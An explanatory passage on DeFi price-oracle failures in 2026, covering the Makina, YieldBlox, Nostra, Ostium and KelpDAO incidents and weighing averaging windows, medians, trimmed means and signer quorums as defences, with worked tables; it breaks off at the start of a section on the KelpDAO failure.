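Makina, a DeFi service that manages pooled funds, did not use a delay. It calculated the value of a fund's shares from the current state of pools on Curve, another automated exchange. On 20 January 2026 an attacker distorted that value with a flash loan of 280 million USDC, a dollar-linked token, according to The Block's *Makina Finance suffers $5 million stablecoin pool exploit* (2026). QuillAudits' *Makina's $4M Exploit (Explained)* reports that the reported share value rose from about 1.01 to 1.33 within a single transaction. Rekt's *MAKINA* (2026)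 puts the loss at $4.13 million.

Curve uses a different pricing rule from Uniswap's, but the weakness was the same. The software didn't average or delay the value, or check whether a 32% jump was plausible. Even a short averaging period would have given the jump no weight. On a normal day, an hour-old value would still have been nearly right, because the value of a share in a dollar-based fund changes slowly. After a real loss, however, depositors who left quickly could redeem their shares at an outdated value.

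This kind of price manipulation was a known risk, and Rekt found that one auditor's scope document had explicitly excluded losses from it. Makina recovered most of the money. QuillAudits puts the amount at more than $3.65 million and reports that 89% of the affected users were made whole within a week. The largest part came from the operator who assembled the block, who had ended up with 920 ether and returned it less a 10% bounty.

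### The price of averaging

A time-averaged price gives little weight to a price that has held only briefly, whether that price is false or true. *Vault as a credit instrument* (Zbandut and Goldstein, 2026) lists delay and manipulation as separate risks for people who deposit money with DeFi lenders. A longer averaging window reduces the risk from manipulation but increases the risk from delay.

Suppose a borrower owes $700 against 1,000 tokens, and the lender allows liquidation once the debt exceeds 80% of the tokens' reported value, which happens when the reported price drops below 87.5 cents. The token has traded steadily at $1 and then starts to fall by one cent a minute. The table below shows when liquidation becomes possible with different arithmetic averages, and what the tokens are really worth by then.

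| Averaging window | Minutes until liquidation | Market value of the tokens | Surplus over the $700 debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (spot price) | 12.5 | $875 | $175 |
| 5 minutes | 15 | $850 | $150 |
| 30 minutes | 27 | $726 | $26 |
| 1 hour | 39 | $613 | −$87 |
| 2 hours | 55 | $452 | −$248 |

The lender gets its money back with plenty to spare if it uses the spot price or a short window, but with a one-hour window, the tokens are already worth less than the debt when the sale begins. This shortfall occurs without any manipulation, even though the average is exactly what the designer specified. The lender could keep a long window and lend less against each deposit, but that would limit how much honest borrowers could borrow every day.

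No averaging window suits every market. *Ormer* (2024), which proposes an alternative price oracle, says that short windows fail to filter out extreme prices and that long ones cause delay and error, which traders can also exploit. *ACon²* attributes an attack on the lender Inverse Finance to an overly short window.

Unlike an average, a median over time ignores any distortion that lasts for less than half the window. After a sudden crash, though, a 30-minute median would stay at the old price for 15 minutes and then switch to the new one. Reading a median-based oracle also costs about three times as much in computing fees as reading a TWAP, according to *Ormer*.

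For new loans, a lender can avoid much of the conflict by valuing collateral at the spot price or the average, whichever is lower. A brief spike doesn't raise the lower figure, and in a crash the lender uses the spot price immediately. If the figure is wrongly low, the only harm is that somebody has to wait for a loan. Liquidation has no similarly cautious option, because acting on a false fall in price harms the borrower and ignoring a real one harms the lender.

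### Distortions that last for several blocks

Once a distortion outlasts a block, the average begins to include it. If other traders can push the price back, the manipulator has to pay again in each block to maintain the distortion. *ACon²* cites research showing that manipulators can reduce this cost, even with a long averaging window, by colluding with block producers, who can leave out the trades that would correct the price.

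Researchers don't yet have a general formula for this case. Müller and colleagues define the minimum cost of keeping a price wrong by a given factor for a given number of blocks, which is what a designer would want to know, but they leave precise lower bounds to future work. They add that some networks limit how many transactions can use one pool at a time, which slows both the manipulator and the traders who would correct the price.

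Hauser suggests, as guidance for operators rather than a proven result, that sustaining a false price should cost more than the gain from either forcing a liquidation that should not happen or preventing one that should. The second gain is easy to overlook. A borrower whose collateral has really collapsed may save a great deal by holding the reported price up for a while, even though the liquidation rule pays out nothing new.

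Tectonic's attacker did not need help from block producers. The price rise lasted about half an hour, so an average over a few minutes would have followed it most of the way up.

### YieldBlox: an average of one trade

YieldBlox DAO's lending pool on the Stellar blockchain used an averaged price. It accepted USTRY, a token that represents US Treasury debt, as collateral. On 22 February 2026, an attacker made USTRY trade at nearly 100 times its usual price and borrowed about $10.2 million, according to Blockaid's *73% Quarantined*.

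The price came from Reflector, an oracle that averaged trades over 300 seconds. It weighted each trade by volume, not by how long the price held. This works well in a busy market, where one odd trade is a small part of the total. The security firm Halborn found that USTRY had not traded in the previous 15 minutes, so the attacker's trade was the only one in the window and received all the weight. The reported price rose from about $1.05 to $106.73.

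A time-weighted average over the same 300 seconds would only have delayed the problem. On an exchange where nobody else is trading, the last price stands until the next trade, so after five minutes the average would have equaled the distorted price. Averaging protects a lender because other people trade against a false price, and here almost nobody was trading. Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar* reports that the only market maker (a trader who stands ready to buy and sell) had withdrawn and that trading had fallen below $1 an hour.

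YieldBlox had a second safeguard, which rejected price changes of more than 10%. But Blockaid explains that the software compared each price only with the one before it. The attacker's trade dominated two updates in a row, so the second matched the first and passed the check. Rekt's *Yieldblox* calculates that the rule then valued about $160,000 of USTRY at $16 million. Stellar's validators later blocked accounts holding about 48 million XLM, the network's own currency, worth some $7.3 million.

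Reflector maintained that it had "quoted correct prices", which was true in the narrow sense that the trade was real. BlockSec's *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026) places the fault with the pool's operator, who configured this price source, rather than with the underlying lending code. That seems right, because the operator, like Tectonic, chose to rely on the price in a nearly empty market.

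A minimum-volume rule would have addressed the problem directly. If there is too little trading in a window, the software treats the price as missing and the gate fails closed. The 10% check would also have been stronger if it had compared new prices with those from previous days, since Treasury debt has no ordinary reason to rise 100-fold. For such a stable asset, a day-long average would have been nearly as accurate as a five-minute one and given the operator hours to notice the trade. The operator could also have checked the token's price against the value of the Treasury debt behind it, which trades in one of the largest markets in the world.

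## Nostra, September 2026: a false source averaged with a true one

At YieldBlox, one trade set the whole average because the oracle had nothing to compare it with. Nostra, a lender on the Starknet blockchain, had an accurate second source, but an attacker still borrowed about $3.5 million against collateral worth almost nothing.

Nostra disclosed the attack on 17 September 2026. One account had borrowed against NSTR, Nostra's own token, at a manipulated price. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) reports that outside trackers valued all the NSTR in circulation at about $550,000 that morning, so the loan was more than six times that amount. An independent researcher known as Sprunky calculated that the price used for the loan was about 8,306 times too high and that the collateral was worth about $421.

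The price came from Pragma, one of Starknet's main oracles, which averaged two quotes for NSTR that it had received less than eleven minutes apart. The quote from the trading service AVNU was sound. The other appears to have come through GeckoTerminal, a website that tracks prices in automated exchange pools. It was the price in a new pool with very little money in it, where a small purchase had raised NSTR from a fraction of a cent to just over $99.

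The published figures fit a simple average of the two quotes. Half of $99 is $49.50, and dividing that by 8,306 gives a true price of about 0.6 cents. The quotes therefore differed by a factor of more than 16,000, a gap that even a crude comparison would have caught.

### How Pragma combines prices

Pragma calculates a price in two steps, according to a tutorial by RareSkills, a training company for blockchain developers. Approved publishers report prices from sources such as exchanges and data vendors, and Pragma takes the median of the reported prices for each source. It then combines the sources' prices by a method the lender's program selects, such as a median, a mean or a time-weighted average. The default in Pragma's software development kit is the median.

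By the usual convention, the median of two prices is their mean, so one false source can still shift the result. The tutorial's claim that the median "prevents any single source from manipulating the result" is true only with three or more sources.

Comparing publishers could not help either. It protects against a publisher that misreports a source, but if three publishers all accurately report the same false quote, their median is that false quote. In its account of building a price feed for another token, Pragma puts selecting good publishers and sources before any calculation.

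According to Rekt, Pragma says it had warned Nostra that the NSTR feed was high-risk. In its statement, Nostra attributed the loan to a manipulated oracle price. The company paused lending, borrowing, withdrawals and liquidations and promised a post-mortem. By 23 September it had not published one, so its reasons for relying on the feed were still unknown.

These accounts are compatible. Pragma supplied a price built from two very different quotes, and Nostra lent millions of dollars based on it. If Pragma did give a warning, it went to people at Nostra, while the lending program received only a number. Nostra also had its own reason to be careful, because in March 2025 it had paused borrowing against two other tokens after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and it admitted at the time that it had no fallback source. A dollar cap on loans against NSTR, like the one that would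 have protected Tectonic, would have limited the loss even with the same faulty price.

### How many false reports a median can absorb

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of false reports that can move a result arbitrarily far. A single false report can do this to a mean, however many true ones there are, while for a median half the reports must be false. The table shows the results when the true price is about $1 and every false report is $100.

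| Sources | False reports | Reported prices | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $1.00, $100 | $50.50 | $50.50 |
| 3 | 1 | $0.99, $1.00, $100 | $34.00 | $1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | $1.00, $100, $100 | $67.00 | $100 |
| 4 | 2 | $0.99, $1.00, $100, $100 | $50.50 | $50.50 |
| 5 | 2 | $0.99, $1.00, $1.01, $100, $100 | $40.60 | $1.01 |

As long as fewer than half the reports are false, the median stays within the range of the true ones. The median can tolerate no false reports with two sources, one with three, and two with five. With four sources it can still tolerate only one, because two false reports would be half the total.

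A median within the range of honest prices can still be inaccurate. In the last row, the false reports raise the median to the highest honest price. The difference is only a cent here, but it would matter if the honest prices were far apart, as they often are for a thinly traded token.

EO, an oracle provider, notes that a weighted median keeps the 50% breakdown point, but the 50% refers to weight, not the number of sources, so a source with more than half the weight sets the price alone.

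Taking medians in layers lowers the tolerance for false reports. Suppose five publishers each report on five sources, giving 25 reports. Three false reports can corrupt the median for one source, and three corrupted medians can corrupt the final median. Nine well-placed false reports, or 36% of the total, can therefore set the price.

### When a mean is the better choice

Established financial benchmarks, such as those for exchange rates and interest rates, mostly use means, while DeFi oracles mostly use medians. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2026) explains the difference by the cost of manipulation in each setting. In its model, a manipulator pays a fixed cost for every price distorted, plus a variable cost that rises with the size of each distortion. The best rule makes it as expensive as possible to shift the result by a given amount.

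If eleven markets all show the true price and moving any one price by *q* dollars costs *q*² dollars, the cheapest way to raise the mean by $1 is to raise all eleven prices by $1, which costs $11. Raising the median by $1 requires moving only six prices and costs $6, so the mean is harder to manipulate. If moving a price by any amount instead costs a flat $10, raising one price by $11 lifts the mean by $1 for $10, while raising the median still requires moving six prices and costs $60.

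Hernando-Veciana proves both patterns in general. The mean is best when fixed costs are negligible and variable costs rise at an increasing rate, and the median is best when variable costs are negligible. He argues that DeFi is often close to the second case, because flash loans can make the size of a distortion almost irrelevant to its cost, while each distorted price still needs its own transaction.

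When both costs matter, the best rule is often a trimmed mean, which drops a share *τ* of the prices at each end and averages the rest. A *τ* of zero gives the mean and a *τ* of one half gives the median. Let *k* be the fixed cost, *c*(*q*) the variable cost of moving a price by *q*, and *Δ* the shift that the manipulator wants. If all the markets start at the same price and fixed costs are large enough, the best share is:

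*τ* = ½ × [1 − *c*′(2*Δ*) / *m*], where *m* = (*k* + *c*(2*Δ*)) / 2*Δ*

Here *c*′ is the cost of pushing a price slightly further, and *m* is the average cost per dollar of the move. With *c*(*q*) = *q*², a target shift of $1 and a fixed cost of $12, the best rule drops a quarter of the prices at each end. A fixed cost of $36 raises that to 40% at each end, which is close to taking the median.

Besides being weaker against small distortions, the median is less precise than the mean when every report is honest. If honest errors follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more reports to match the mean's precision in a large sample. That loss of precision is acceptable for a token like NSTR, since Hernando-Veciana finds that shallower pools call for more trimming and, in the limit, for the median. But he assumes a large number of prices, and trimming can't help a lender that has only two.

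### The Vesu liquidations and sources that fail together

On 4 September, thirteen days before Nostra's announcement, Pragma briefly supplied wrong prices to Vesu, another Starknet lender. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) reports that the error led to the liquidation of 47 borrowing positions and affected about $3 million of collateral. Vesu said its own contracts had worked as intended and that it was working with Pragma and others to recover users' money. Whale Alert's summary doesn't give the cause of the wrong prices.

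Auditors had described this outcome a year earlier. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Vesu V2 Smart Contracts* (2025) says that Vesu checks how recent a Pragma price is and how many sources went into it. Beyond those checks, it lists Pragma as "fully trusted" and gives wrongful liquidations or undercollateralised borrowing as the worst case. In September 2026, Vesu had wrongful liquidations and Nostra had undercollateralised borrowing. OpenZeppelin (2025) also audited Vesu V2, including the code that reads prices. Neither firm found a critical flaw, but both were examining Vesu's code, not Pragma's prices.

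Requiring a minimum number of sources helps only to the extent that the sources fail independently. If each source is wrong 1% of the time, always in the same direction, and the errors are independent, the median of three sources is wrong about once in 3,400 readings and the median of five about once in 100,000. If one error in ten instead has a cause that affects every source at once, those rates rise to about one in 800 and one in 990. Adding more sources cannot bring the rate below one in 1,000.

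Price sources can share a market, so ten websites that quote the same exchange pool will all repeat any distortion in it. Even separate markets offer limited protection if a buyer can afford to move prices in several of them, as the attacker at Venus did.

They can also share a data vendor. RareSkills lists both Binance, a large exchange, and the oracle network Chainlink among Pragma's sources. Chainlink gets its prices from vendors that collect them from exchanges, so a feed that uses both sources may count some of the same trades twice.

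Shared software is harder to see from a list of sources. Nostra, Vesu and two other Starknet services relied on the same Pragma contract. Asymmetric Research's *All Roads Lead to Panic* describes a missing permission check in that contract, which could have let an outsider disable its main price feeds. Pragma fixed the flaw after a private report. Adding more exchanges as price sources would not have protected the lenders that read from the contract.

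The smallest number of separate failures that could corrupt half the sources is a more useful measure than the number of sources. To find it, a designer has to trace each source back to the trades, companies and code behind it. Similarly, a shop might look up a lost parcel in the courier's database, on the courier's tracking page and in a marketplace's app, but all three may depend on one driver's scan.

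### Chainlink and Pyth

Large oracle networks take medians of many reports. Chainlink combines prices in three layers. Data vendors first merge prices from many exchanges. Each node, a separately operated computer that reports to the network, then takes the median of several vendors' figures, which Chainlink says protects against outliers and vendors' outages. Finally, a smart contract combines the nodes' answers. According to Chainlink's *Decentralized Data Model*, the contract updates the price only if a minimum number of nodes respond.

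If too few nodes respond, the feed keeps the last price. A lender that reads the feed then receives an old price instead of an error, so its gate also has to check when the price was last updated.

These layers protect against faulty nodes and vendors, but a distortion in a token's only real market can pass through all three. Chainlink's *Selecting Quality Data Feeds* grades feeds by the pricing risk of the underlying market, warns that every feed carries some risk, and tells developers to design for those risks. Pragma's reported warning to Nostra divided responsibility in much the same way. A developer can act on the grade by writing it into the rule, for example as a lower borrowing cap for riskier feeds.

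Pyth, another large network, publishes a measure of uncertainty with each price. According to its current documentation, its software takes the median of publishers' prices and calculates a confidence interval from the interquartile range, the distance between the prices one quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted list. An aggregation proposal by Pyth Network describes a more elaborate median that also accounts for the uncertainty each publisher reports.

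The next table shows how an interquartile range responds to false reports when the true price is $1.

| Five reported prices | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| $0.98, $0.99, $1.00, $1.01, $1.02 | $1.00 | $0.02 |
| $0.98, $0.99, $1.00, $1.01, $100 | $1.00 | $0.02 |
| $0.98, $0.99, $1.00, $100, $100 | $1.00 | $99.01 |
| $100, $100, $100, $100, $100 | $100 | $0.00 |

With two false reports, the median is still right but the range is enormous. The wide range is an early warning, because one more false report would corrupt the price. The range gives no warning in the last row, where all the sources are wrong in the same way, because it measures only how much they disagree.

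The warning also has no effect unless the lender's gate reads it. A cautious lender could value collateral at the price minus the range. In the third row, this would value the collateral at zero, so the gate would block the loan.

### What to do when sources disagree

Nostra's quotes of 0.6 cents and $99 show how differently the common responses to disagreement work.

| Response | Result for NSTR | Main drawback |
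|---|---|---|
| Blend the quotes | A price of about $49.50, and the loan goes through | One false source is enough to move the price |
| Discard outliers | No result, because neither of two quotes is the outlier | The first exchange to show a real change can look like an outlier |
| Require at least three sources | No price and no loan | Some tokens may never have three independent sources |
| Refuse if quotes differ by more than 10% | No price and no loan | One false source can stop the service |

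Blending is the only response that lets the loan through, though it does ensure that a price is always available. Several systems combine the other responses. DIA's Lumina oracle requires a minimum number of inputs before it produces a value. Alula's *Aggregated Price Oracle*, an optional component for lending markets on Stellar, takes a median and checks that every source is recent. It also has a circuit breaker, which halts updates after a rapid, large move, such as 10% within five minutes. A breaker with that setting would have stopped the NSTR price, but it would also halt updates in a real crash.

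Pragma's reply to a lender includes the number of sources and the time of the last update, so a program can apply some of these checks itself. The sample contract in RareSkills' tutorial keeps only the price, so developers who copy it would lose the information that a price came from just two sources.

Refusing to act does little harm with new loans but is riskier with existing ones. Asymmetric Research warned that if Pragma's feeds stopped, lenders could not liquidate failing loans and unpaid debt would build up. A borrower facing liquidation might make the sources disagree in order to delay it.

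A lender can apply its rule to each source's price separately, and make a loan or liquidate collateral only if every result permits it. The lowest price then limits the size of a loan. At 0.6 cents, the NSTR collateral would have supported a loan of no more than $421. Liquidation depends on the highest price, so one false low quote can't cause borrowers to lose their collateral.

Using the lower of two quotes for loans also makes manipulation much more expensive. Müller and colleagues compare this rule with taking the midpoint of two equally weighted pools. A manipulator has to raise the price in both pools under the lower-quote rule, but under the midpoint rule it's enough to raise the price further in the pool that is cheaper to manipulate. If one pool holds $1 million on its dollar side and the other holds $10,000, their formulas give a cost of about $122,500 to double the combined price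 with the lower quote and $3,100 with the midpoint.

If every source had to agree, a single source stuck at a high price would block a liquidation that the lender needs. With three independent sources, the lender could instead require any two to agree. For a rule that compares a price with a threshold, this gives the same result as applying the rule to the median.

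## Ostium, July 2026: a false price with a valid signature

On 15 July 2026 the trading service Ostium paid out $23.75 million on bitcoin prices that an attacker had invented. The attacker had gained access to the systems that supply Ostium's prices, and the false reports carried valid signatures. Nostra's false quote, by contrast, came from a pool in which somebody had made a real purchase.

Ostium runs on the Arbitrum blockchain. Its users bet on the prices of stocks, currencies, commodities and some cryptocurrencies without owning them. Other users, called liquidity providers, deposit the dollar-linked token USDC in a shared vault, which pays the traders who win. Leaving out fees, the rule for a bet on a rising price is:

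profit = size of position × (closing price / opening price − 1)

Both prices come from a data feed. *The Ostium Exploit* (Sawinyh, 2026) explains that gold and Apple shares have no deep market on a blockchain, so Ostium cannot read their prices from an exchange pool. Instead, an outside system signs a price report whenever a trade needs one, and an automated program called a forwarder delivers it to Ostium's contracts.

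The ledger shows bitcoin positions that opened at exactly $5,000 and closed at roughly $60,000, near the market price, in a single transaction. By the formula, each would earn 11 times its size. Ostium also offers leverage, which makes a position larger than the deposit behind it. Sawinyh found that a deposit of about $1,000 returned $11.86 million, half the eventual loss. The rest left the vault within about five minutes.

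At Tectonic, the attacker needed millions of dollars to move a thin market. Bitcoin's market is the deepest in cryptocurrency, but its depth didn't protect Ostium, because the attacker could create a false price by breaking into a computer system, without trading in that market.

Accounts of the break-in differ slightly. The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026) summarises the company's post-mortem, which attributes the exploit to unauthorised access to off-chain infrastructure (ordinary servers outside the blockchain) and reports no evidence of a flaw in the contracts. Galaxy Research's *Ostium Left an Opening for Exploiters and $24m Went Out the Door* says more specifically that the attacker held an authorised signer's key and a registered forwarder. The difference affects the choice of defence, because special hardware can stop a thief from copying a key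 but will still sign false prices if the thief controls the server that sends it data to sign.

### What a digital signature proves

Software signs a message by combining it with a private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the message. The check fails if even one digit of the message has changed, and nobody can feasibly produce a passing signature without the private key. A valid signature therefore proves origin (the message came from someone able to use that key) and integrity (the message is exactly what they signed).

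A valid signature does not prove that a price is true or current. The calculation for signing "bitcoin costs $5,000" is the same as for signing the real price, and a signature from last year still passes verification today. Signers usually include the time in the message, but the signature does not prove that the time is correct either.

Ostium's verifier, the contract that vetted price reports, identified the key that had signed each report and checked that it was on a list of authorised signers. QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026) describes this as the only check, and a signature from one authorised signer was enough to pass it. The check established which key had signed the reported state *r*, but not who was using the key or whether *r* matched the true state *s*.

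Ostium had assumed that this part of the system was trustworthy. Rekt's *Ostium* found that the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded any flaw that required a compromised forwarder. Zellic, one of Ostium's auditors, had warned in November 2025 that a compromised forwarder could do more harm than the examples in its report showed. According to Rekt, Ostium fixed the specific example but not the general problem. Zellic's first audit, in 2024, had explicitly excluded key custody and infrastructure, which is normal for a code audit but means that somebody else has to examine them.

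### Checks that would have caught the price

Several ordinary checks could have stood between the signature and the payout.

| Gap | Check | Effect on the false $5,000 price | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report may not be current | Reject reports from the future or more than a few seconds old | Blocks it if the timestamp is wrong | Whoever controls the signer also writes the timestamp |
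| The price may be false | Compare it with a second source | Blocks it | Some assets have no independent source at all hours |
| The price may be implausible | Limit how far it can move in a given time | Blocks it | Can halt trading in a real crash |
| One signer may be compromised | Require several signers | Blocks it if the attacker controls too few keys | The keys may share a weakness |
| All of these may fail | Cap total payouts per hour | Allows it but limits the loss | Some honest winners have to wait |

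According to Galaxy Research, the attacker used a report with a timestamp in the future. A rule that sets only a maximum age does not catch this, because a report from the future has a negative age. The contract needs to limit how far the timestamp can be from the blockchain's own clock in either direction. This is still the weakest check in the table, because an attacker who can get any message signed can probably get one signed with the right time.

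Checking the price against a second source is much stronger because the attacker would have to corrupt that source as well. A second source would have been easy to find for bitcoin, which trades on many exchanges. The false price was 92% below the market, so even a check that allowed a 50% difference would have blocked it. A good comparison is harder to get for a stock when its exchange is closed overnight.

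Comparison checks sometimes leave a system without a price. This happened to an index of the TrueFi token's dollar price on 16 July, the day after the Ostium attack. CF Benchmarks' *CALCULATION FAILURE of TrueFi* (2026) explains that prices on the index's source exchanges had diverged so far that every exchange breached the limit for suspect data. The rules excluded all of them, so the index failed closed and had no value to publish.

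A limit on how much a price can change works best when it depends on the time elapsed. Ostium's false trades opened and closed in the same transaction, so no time had passed and an accurate price would hardly have moved. The limit also needs a longer price history than the single previous price that YieldBlox's software used.

Leverage magnifies price errors, so a wide tolerance for price changes is risky even if it blocks a twelvefold jump. If a position is 50 times the size of the deposit, a 1% error in the price is worth half the deposit. This is one reason to limit payouts as well as prices. Ostium paused trading within the hour, but the theft took five minutes. A cap of $1 million an hour on trading profits, together with the pause, would probably have limited the loss to between $1 million and $2 million.

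Galaxy Research opposes throttling withdrawals, which is one version of this defence. It argues that an operator who can delay withdrawals can also censor users, that regulators will ask operators to use that power, and that users who cannot withdraw will trade claims on their locked funds, which creates new risks. It would rather operators protect their keys and add redundancy to their verifiers. These are serious objections to holding back users' deposits, but they apply less to a cap on profits a trader made seconds earlier, since the trader can still be allowed to withdraw the deposit.

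Ostium did have one effective limit, the separation of traders' collateral from the vault. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) notes that the two sat in different contracts and that the attack did not affect the collateral. The liquidity providers bore the loss, and at the end of July Ostium was still finishing a recovery plan for them. Trading had resumed on 23 July on new infrastructure.

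### How many signers to require

In February 2026 Ostium had authorised four signers for its verifier, according to Rekt. When any one signer's signature is enough, each added signer increases the risk by giving an attacker another signer to compromise.

Suppose that each signer has a probability *p* of being under an attacker's control at some point in a year, independently of the others. If a report needs *k* signatures from a group of *n*, the chance that the attacker can forge one is the chance of controlling at least *k* signers:

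P(forgery) = sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* signers from *n*. When one signature is enough, the sum reduces to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5% and four signers, that is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%.

The formula for three of five signers has three terms. There are ten ways to lose exactly three signers, and together they contribute 0.113%. Losing exactly four adds 0.003%, and losing all five adds almost nothing. The total is about 0.12%.

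Requiring more signatures also makes an outage more likely. The last column of the table shows the chance that too few signers are available at a given moment, assuming each is offline 5% of the time, again independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Chance of forgery | Chance of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| One signer, one required | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of four | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
| Any two of four | 1.4% | 0.05% |
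| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All four of four | 0.0006% | 18.5% |

Accepting any one of four signers makes sense to an engineer who mainly worries that trades will stall. That rule is almost always available, but forgery is nearly four times as likely as with a single signer. Requiring two of four cuts the forgery risk by a factor of 13 and still keeps outages rare. The 5% figure is illustrative, but the ranking holds for any small *p*.

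These figures assume that the signers are compromised independently. Suppose an operator requires three signatures of five but keeps three of the keys on one server, which has a 5% chance of compromise. Whoever takes over that server can sign without the other two signers, so the chance of forgery is back to 5%, the same as with a single signer. If only two keys share the server, the chance is about 0.7%, still six times the figure for independent signers.

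An administrator who can reach every key has the same effect. If the five keys are on separate servers but one administrator's account can open them all, and that account has a 1% chance of compromise, the chance of forgery rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Almost all of that risk comes from the account, so adding a sixth or seventh signer would hardly reduce it, but removing the account's access to three of the five keys would.

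The same problem limits how much a quorum could have helped Ostium. QuillAudits sensibly recommends requiring more than one independent signer. But if all four signing keys were reachable from the systems the attacker entered, the attacker could have satisfied a three-signature rule by signing the same false price with three of them.

Real independence means different organisations, machines, software and sources of data. OpenZeppelin's *lessons from kelpdao hack*, written after attackers misled a verifier of ledger state in April 2026, passes on similar advice from the emergency-response group SEAL 911. The group recommends that no single entity control several validators and that operators do sensitive work on their own machines instead of on shared cloud services.

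### Bonzo Lend and Hydration: faults in the check itself

Ostium's verifier correctly recognised an authorised signature, but at two lenders in 2026, the check on whether a price report was genuine failed.

Bonzo Lend, on the Hedera blockchain, lost about $9.05 million in July. The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* reports that the fault was in a verifier supplied by Supra, an outside oracle provider. The verifier accepted an artificial price for a token called SAUCE, and Bonzo Lend then made loans against the token at that price. A second person borrowed about $1 million more but promised to return it. Supra has since repaired the verifier.

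Hydration, a lender and exchange in the Polkadot group of blockchains, reported a similar attack on 3 December. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* reports that the attacker forged a price update and took about that amount. EconoTimes' *Hydration Plans to Reopen EVM Deposits and Transfers in Stages* (2026) reports that Hydration blames Frontier, shared software that lets programs written for Ethereum run on other blockchains. A lender can therefore review its own rule and its oracle's code and still be exposed to a fault in the software they run on.

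Requiring a quorum of signatures does not prevent this kind of failure, because code that can accept one forged signature can accept several. The direct remedies are to repair the code, test it with both valid and invalid reports, and have a second, separately written verifier check the same report.

A plausibility check works whether the authentication failed because of a stolen key or a bug. Antipov (2026), in *Нарисовал $2 миллиарда — забрал реальные деньги*, gives the false price at Hydration as $2 billion for one unit of an asset called SPY. Almost any upper bound would have rejected it. Such bounds take little effort to add and protect against faults that nobody has found yet, but operators sometimes leave them out because a valid signature seems to make them redundant.

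Hydration also had a withdrawal limit, and its results count against Galaxy Research's position. Antipov reports that the assets the limit blocked were used to repay about $4.91 million of the fraudulent loans, more than twice the amount that escaped.

### Proving where data came from

A contract that accepts signed prices relies on the signer to copy them honestly from a source. Researchers have tried to remove that reliance by proving that the data came from a particular website.

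TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary connections between browsers and websites, does not provide such a proof. It assures the user that the data comes from the named site, but the user cannot prove this to anyone else with a saved copy of the conversation. After the opening exchange, both sides hold the same secret keys, so the user could have written the website's half.

Town Crier, which Fan Zhang and colleagues presented in 2016, runs a program in an enclave, a sealed area of an Intel processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The program connects directly to the website, extracts the requested fact and signs it. The processor also issues an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running. If the hardware is sound, a contract can rely on the answer without trusting the person who runs the machine.

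DECO, which Zhang and other colleagues presented in 2020, needs no special hardware. The user and a verifier each hold a share of the secret keys for the user's connection to the website, so neither can forge the website's reply alone. The user commits to the reply before learning the verifier's share and can't change it afterward. A zero-knowledge proof then lets the user show that one statement about the reply is true, such as "the balance is above $1,000", without revealing the rest. The website doesn't have to cooperate or even know about it.

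TLSNotary, an open-source project, and a group of newer products often called zkTLS develop the same idea. A smart contract cannot take part in a live web connection, so in many designs a verifier, or notary, takes part on its behalf and signs the result. A user and a notary who collude can then forge any result, so the contract again needs several independent notaries, and the same quorum arithmetic applies.

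Both approaches depend on technology that can fail. In October 2025 academic researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that extracted the keys Intel processors use to attest to protected programs. The attacks require physical access to the machine. This requirement gives some protection to a company renting a server in a guarded data centre, but much less when the machine's owner is the potential attacker. White's *Assume it's cooked* reports a warning from Ethereum Foundation researchers that BN254, an elliptic curve used in many zero-knowledge proofs, is no longer safe. Any web-data proof built on that curve would need replacing.

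If Ostium's contracts had required proof that each bitcoin price came from a named exchange, the attacker could not have invented a price just by controlling Ostium's own servers. They would also have had to defeat the proof system or corrupt the exchange's data. Such proof improves on a signature alone because it stops an intermediary from making up the value.

Proof of origin does not protect against a false value on the website itself. The price-tracking site behind Nostra's bad quote appears to have accurately displayed a distorted pool price, so a proof of origin for that quote would have been valid. A shop could obtain proof that the courier's server sent a page listing a parcel as lost, and the page could still be wrong. The proof is weaker still if the website publishes text from its users, because it shows only that the site's server sent the words, which a stranger may have written.

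How much a proof of origin establishes therefore depends on whether the website's owner determines the fact or only reports it. A bank's page is close to conclusive about an account balance, because the bank's own records largely determine the balance. A courier's page only reports on a parcel that is somewhere else, so a gate still needs evidence from someone who has seen the parcel, or a limit on how much it will refund without that evidence.

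## KelpDAO, April 2026: a verifier shown a false copy of the ledger

On 18 April 2026, KelpDAO's bridge between blockchains released tokens worth about $292 million in response to a transaction that had never happened. The message that triggered the release carried a valid signature, as the false prices at Ostium did. This time the signer worked normally, but the servers it relied on sent it false data about another ledger. The attacker had not obtained a signing key or taken over the signing software.

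KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether locked up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. A bridge lets holders use rsETH on other chains, such as Arbitrum and Unichain. The bridge's contract on Ethereum, called the adapter, locks the tokens, and a contract on the other chain mints (creates) the same number of copies. To reverse the transfer, the holder burns (destroys) the copies and the adapter releases the originals.

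The adapter should therefore release tokens only if somebody has burned copies on the other chain, but a contract on Ethereum cannot read Unichain's ledger. Kelp's bridge used LayerZero, a messaging service in which each application chooses one or more verifiers. A verifier watches the chain where a message begins, waits until a reversal is unlikely, and signs a statement of what happened. The adapter releases tokens once every required verifier has signed.

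The verifier gets its information from RPC (remote procedure call) nodes, servers that hold a copy of a blockchain and answer queries about it. The reported state *r* passes from these servers to the verifier and then to the adapter, and the signature protects only the second step.

### What failed on 18 April

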